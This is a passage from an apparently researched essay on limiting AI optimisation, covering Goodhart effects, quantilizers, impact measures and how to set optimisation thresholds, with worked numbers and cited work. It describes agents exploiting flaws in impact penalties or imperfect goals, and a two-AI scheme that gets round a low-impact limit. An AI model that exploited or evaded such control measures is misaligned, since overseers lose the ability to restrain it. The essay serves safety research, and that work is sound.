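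The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from the intuition that optimising an imperfect stand-in is inefficient but not doomed, which is correct in a simple case. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% of plans by score have an average true value of 1.9, and the top millionth average 3.5. If the score had no error, these averages would be 2.7 and 4.9. The error wastes 29% of the benefit at both levels, but more optimisation always raises the average true value. Limiting the agent to the top 1% instead of the top millionth would therefore lose 1.6 units of true value and prevent no harm.

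The post concludes that this story is too optimistic, because it fails for the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier. In the post's model, the average true value of the highest-scoring plans then falls back towards the average for all plans, so strong optimisation ends up no worse than choosing at random. It does worse only if the agent's goal overrates harmful plans in particular. A reviewer of the post thought it implausible that errors would be independent of true value, because a stand-in goal typically behaves differently in different domains. The pink-car goal, for instance, works well for ordinary paint jobs but goes wrong for plans that convert all reachable matter, which score highly and do enormous damage.

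Correcting the written goal would not remove every error. Maier and colleagues argue that in all realistic settings, training fails to produce a model that fully satisfies its training objective. Strong optimisation could also exploit this gap between the written goal and the trained model.

### Useful tasks can be improbable too

A limit on improbable plans also excludes useful ones, because some goals can't be achieved by likely plans. Altair (2023), in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asked why an agent shouldn't avoid the most extreme actions by taking the one at the 99th percentile. One reply was that this works for stacking blocks but not for curing cancer, because no ordinary plan cures cancer.

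The AI could instead choose a 99th-percentile action at every step, but then the quantilizer's guarantee wouldn't cover the whole plan, as with the robot at the bank vault. According to the reply, moderating each step this way might still have some benefit.

As with the chemists looking for a new drug, a ratio limit loose enough for near-certain success can raise the risk of disaster by the same factor. The margin of safety is therefore the number of bits for the disaster minus the number for the task. If the task takes 20 bits and the disaster 30, the margin is 10 bits, and the risk of disaster is at most about one in a thousand. But suppose the task is to enter a 40-digit password, and a different 40-digit code opens the floodgates of a dam. Measured against random digits, each takes 133 bits, so the margin is zero. A limit loose enough to let the AI enter the password every time would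 then also let it open the floodgates every time.

A designer can exempt one kind of success from the limit. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and if the AI is off, a random recommendation goes out instead. Later, the owners announce whether the recommended share did better than all the others. The AI may raise the probability of that announcement from 1/1000 to nearly 1, which takes about 10 bits of optimisation. But if it comes, the rest of the world has to look much as it would after a lucky random choice. The exemption requires the success to have a reasonable chance without the AI, so it doesn't help much with a task that ordinary methods almost never achieve.

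Sometimes success requires a large impact. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, a low-impact AI can't aim the laser that would deflect it, because saving the Earth changes too much. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs. Each calculates one of the laser's two coordinates and considers only the case where the other AI is off, in which the laser will miss and little will change. Since both AIs are actually on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can notice each other.

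Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose view appears in the replies to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, thinks it is hard to design an impact measure that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe, and still leaves the AI able to do useful things. He expects a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two conditions. The dam example raises the same problem, because a person can easily tell the password from the floodgate code, but only by knowing what each one is for.

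### Choosing the threshold

One method, mentioned earlier for AUP, is to relax a strict limit slowly until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe, because one small adjustment might take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. There may also be no safe range. News that the AI did anything at all could influence economic policy or the development of AI, so every useful action might count as a large impact.

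Carey's work offers a way to calculate the threshold. Suppose that the unstated part of the reward is never positive, and that the human demonstrations lose at most k of it on average. From a theorem of Taylor's that Carey extends, a quantilizer's total reward is then at least

$$E_{q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

where the first term is its expected stated utility. A smaller q raises the first term, but it also raises the loss that the agent might cause. The best q is the one that makes the whole expression as large as possible.

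Take the human painter from the section on quantilizers, who applies three coats 5% of the time, two coats 20% and one coat 60%, and otherwise leaves the car grey. The stated utilities are 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0. The best settings are then:

| Unstated loss k | Best q | Highest ratio allowed | Guaranteed total | Guarantee from copying the painter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 5% | 20 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
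| 0.01 | 25% | 4 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 85% | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

At k = 0.01, the agent should narrow its choice to the top quarter of plans and no further. Narrowing to the top 5% would add only 0.016 to the stated utility but 0.16 to the possible loss. At k = 0.05, it should rule out only the grey car. If the possible loss is larger than the painter's average score, the agent should copy the painter.

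This calculation requires a value for k. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) objects that developers don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. He proposes measuring how reliable the AI's estimate of value is and deriving the limit from that.

In the simplest version, which Taylor had already worked out, the developer knows that the estimated value of ordinary plans differs from the true value by at most k on average. The same expression is then a lower bound on the true value, so the table still applies, with k as the average error. A developer can estimate k by having people judge jobs that were not used in training. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.01 over 10,000 such jobs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, then gives 95% confidence that the true average is below 0.022, and the best q is 85%. With 100,000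 jobs, the bound falls to 0.014 and the best q to 25%, so better evidence about the goal justifies stronger optimisation.

Gillen's own version uses a probability distribution over possible utility functions instead of a single estimate. Let G(p) be the set of utility functions that the measured reliability can't rule out when the agent draws its policies π from the distribution p. The set grows as p concentrates on a smaller share of ordinary policies. The agent chooses the distribution with the best worst case:

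$$p^*=\arg\max_p\;\min_{V\in G(p)}E_{\pi\sim p}[V(\pi)]$$

The result is often similar to a quantilizer, but it sometimes also leaves out the highest-scoring policies because the estimates of their value are too uncertain.

Developers can also derive a bound on the error from theory, without extra test data, but such bounds can be very loose. Gillen mentions one that puts the error of a program that recognises handwritten digits below about 16%, when the estimated true error is 1.8%. An agent that relied on such a bound would optimise far less than it safely could. A more serious limitation is that the test jobs have to resemble the jobs the AI will do, and people have to be able to judge them. A small average error on paint jobs gives no information about plans that human painters never carry out.

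One commenter on Gillen's post said that nearly every way of restraining an agent is the best answer to some worst-case problem. Developers therefore have to ask which of these problems they face, since the answer can change the recommended behaviour a lot. In reply to Altair, Gillen notes that if one knew exactly how the errors were distributed, the agent should calculate the best percentile and take the action at that percentile every time. But he warns that this approach can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is a disaster, and that the disasters score higher than all other plans. An agent that always takes the plan exactly one 70,000th of the way from the top never causes a disaster. If one plan in 50,000 is a disaster instead, the same agent causes one every time. A quantilizer that draws at random from the top thousandth has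 a 1% risk in the first case and 2% in the second. Fischer and colleagues (2023) investigated variations of the quantilizer with Gillen in *AISC team report*.

Even when a threshold is well calculated, people can be tempted to keep allowing slightly more optimisation. When another commenter raised this problem, Gillen agreed, but hoped people would be less inclined to change a number that comes from a theory than one picked by hand.

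### Mild optimisation compared with impact measures

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, had the same worry about a setting that trades safety against capability. In his answer to Turner's question, he said he would prefer a theory that developers could use to find the setting that gets them the most of what they want. He thought mild optimisation was more likely to lead to such a theory than impact measures, partly because he found quantilizers mathematically neater. Gillen believes his proposal is exactly what Demski asked for. It does derive the setting from a stated aim, but only under Gillen's assumptions about the test data.

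Like Arbital, Demski objects that an agent optimising hard against an impact measure is likely to exploit any flaw in it. If developers block one harmful plan, the agent looks for the most similar plan they haven't blocked. A flawed penalty could make an agent more dangerous than it would be with no penalty.

He concedes that a mild optimiser may cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact system would try hard to avoid one. He considers negligence the easier problem to solve. That seems right if the baseline is a trained operator who almost never touches the wrong valve. If the baseline operator is careless, mildness does little to protect the town, and a working impact penalty would help more.
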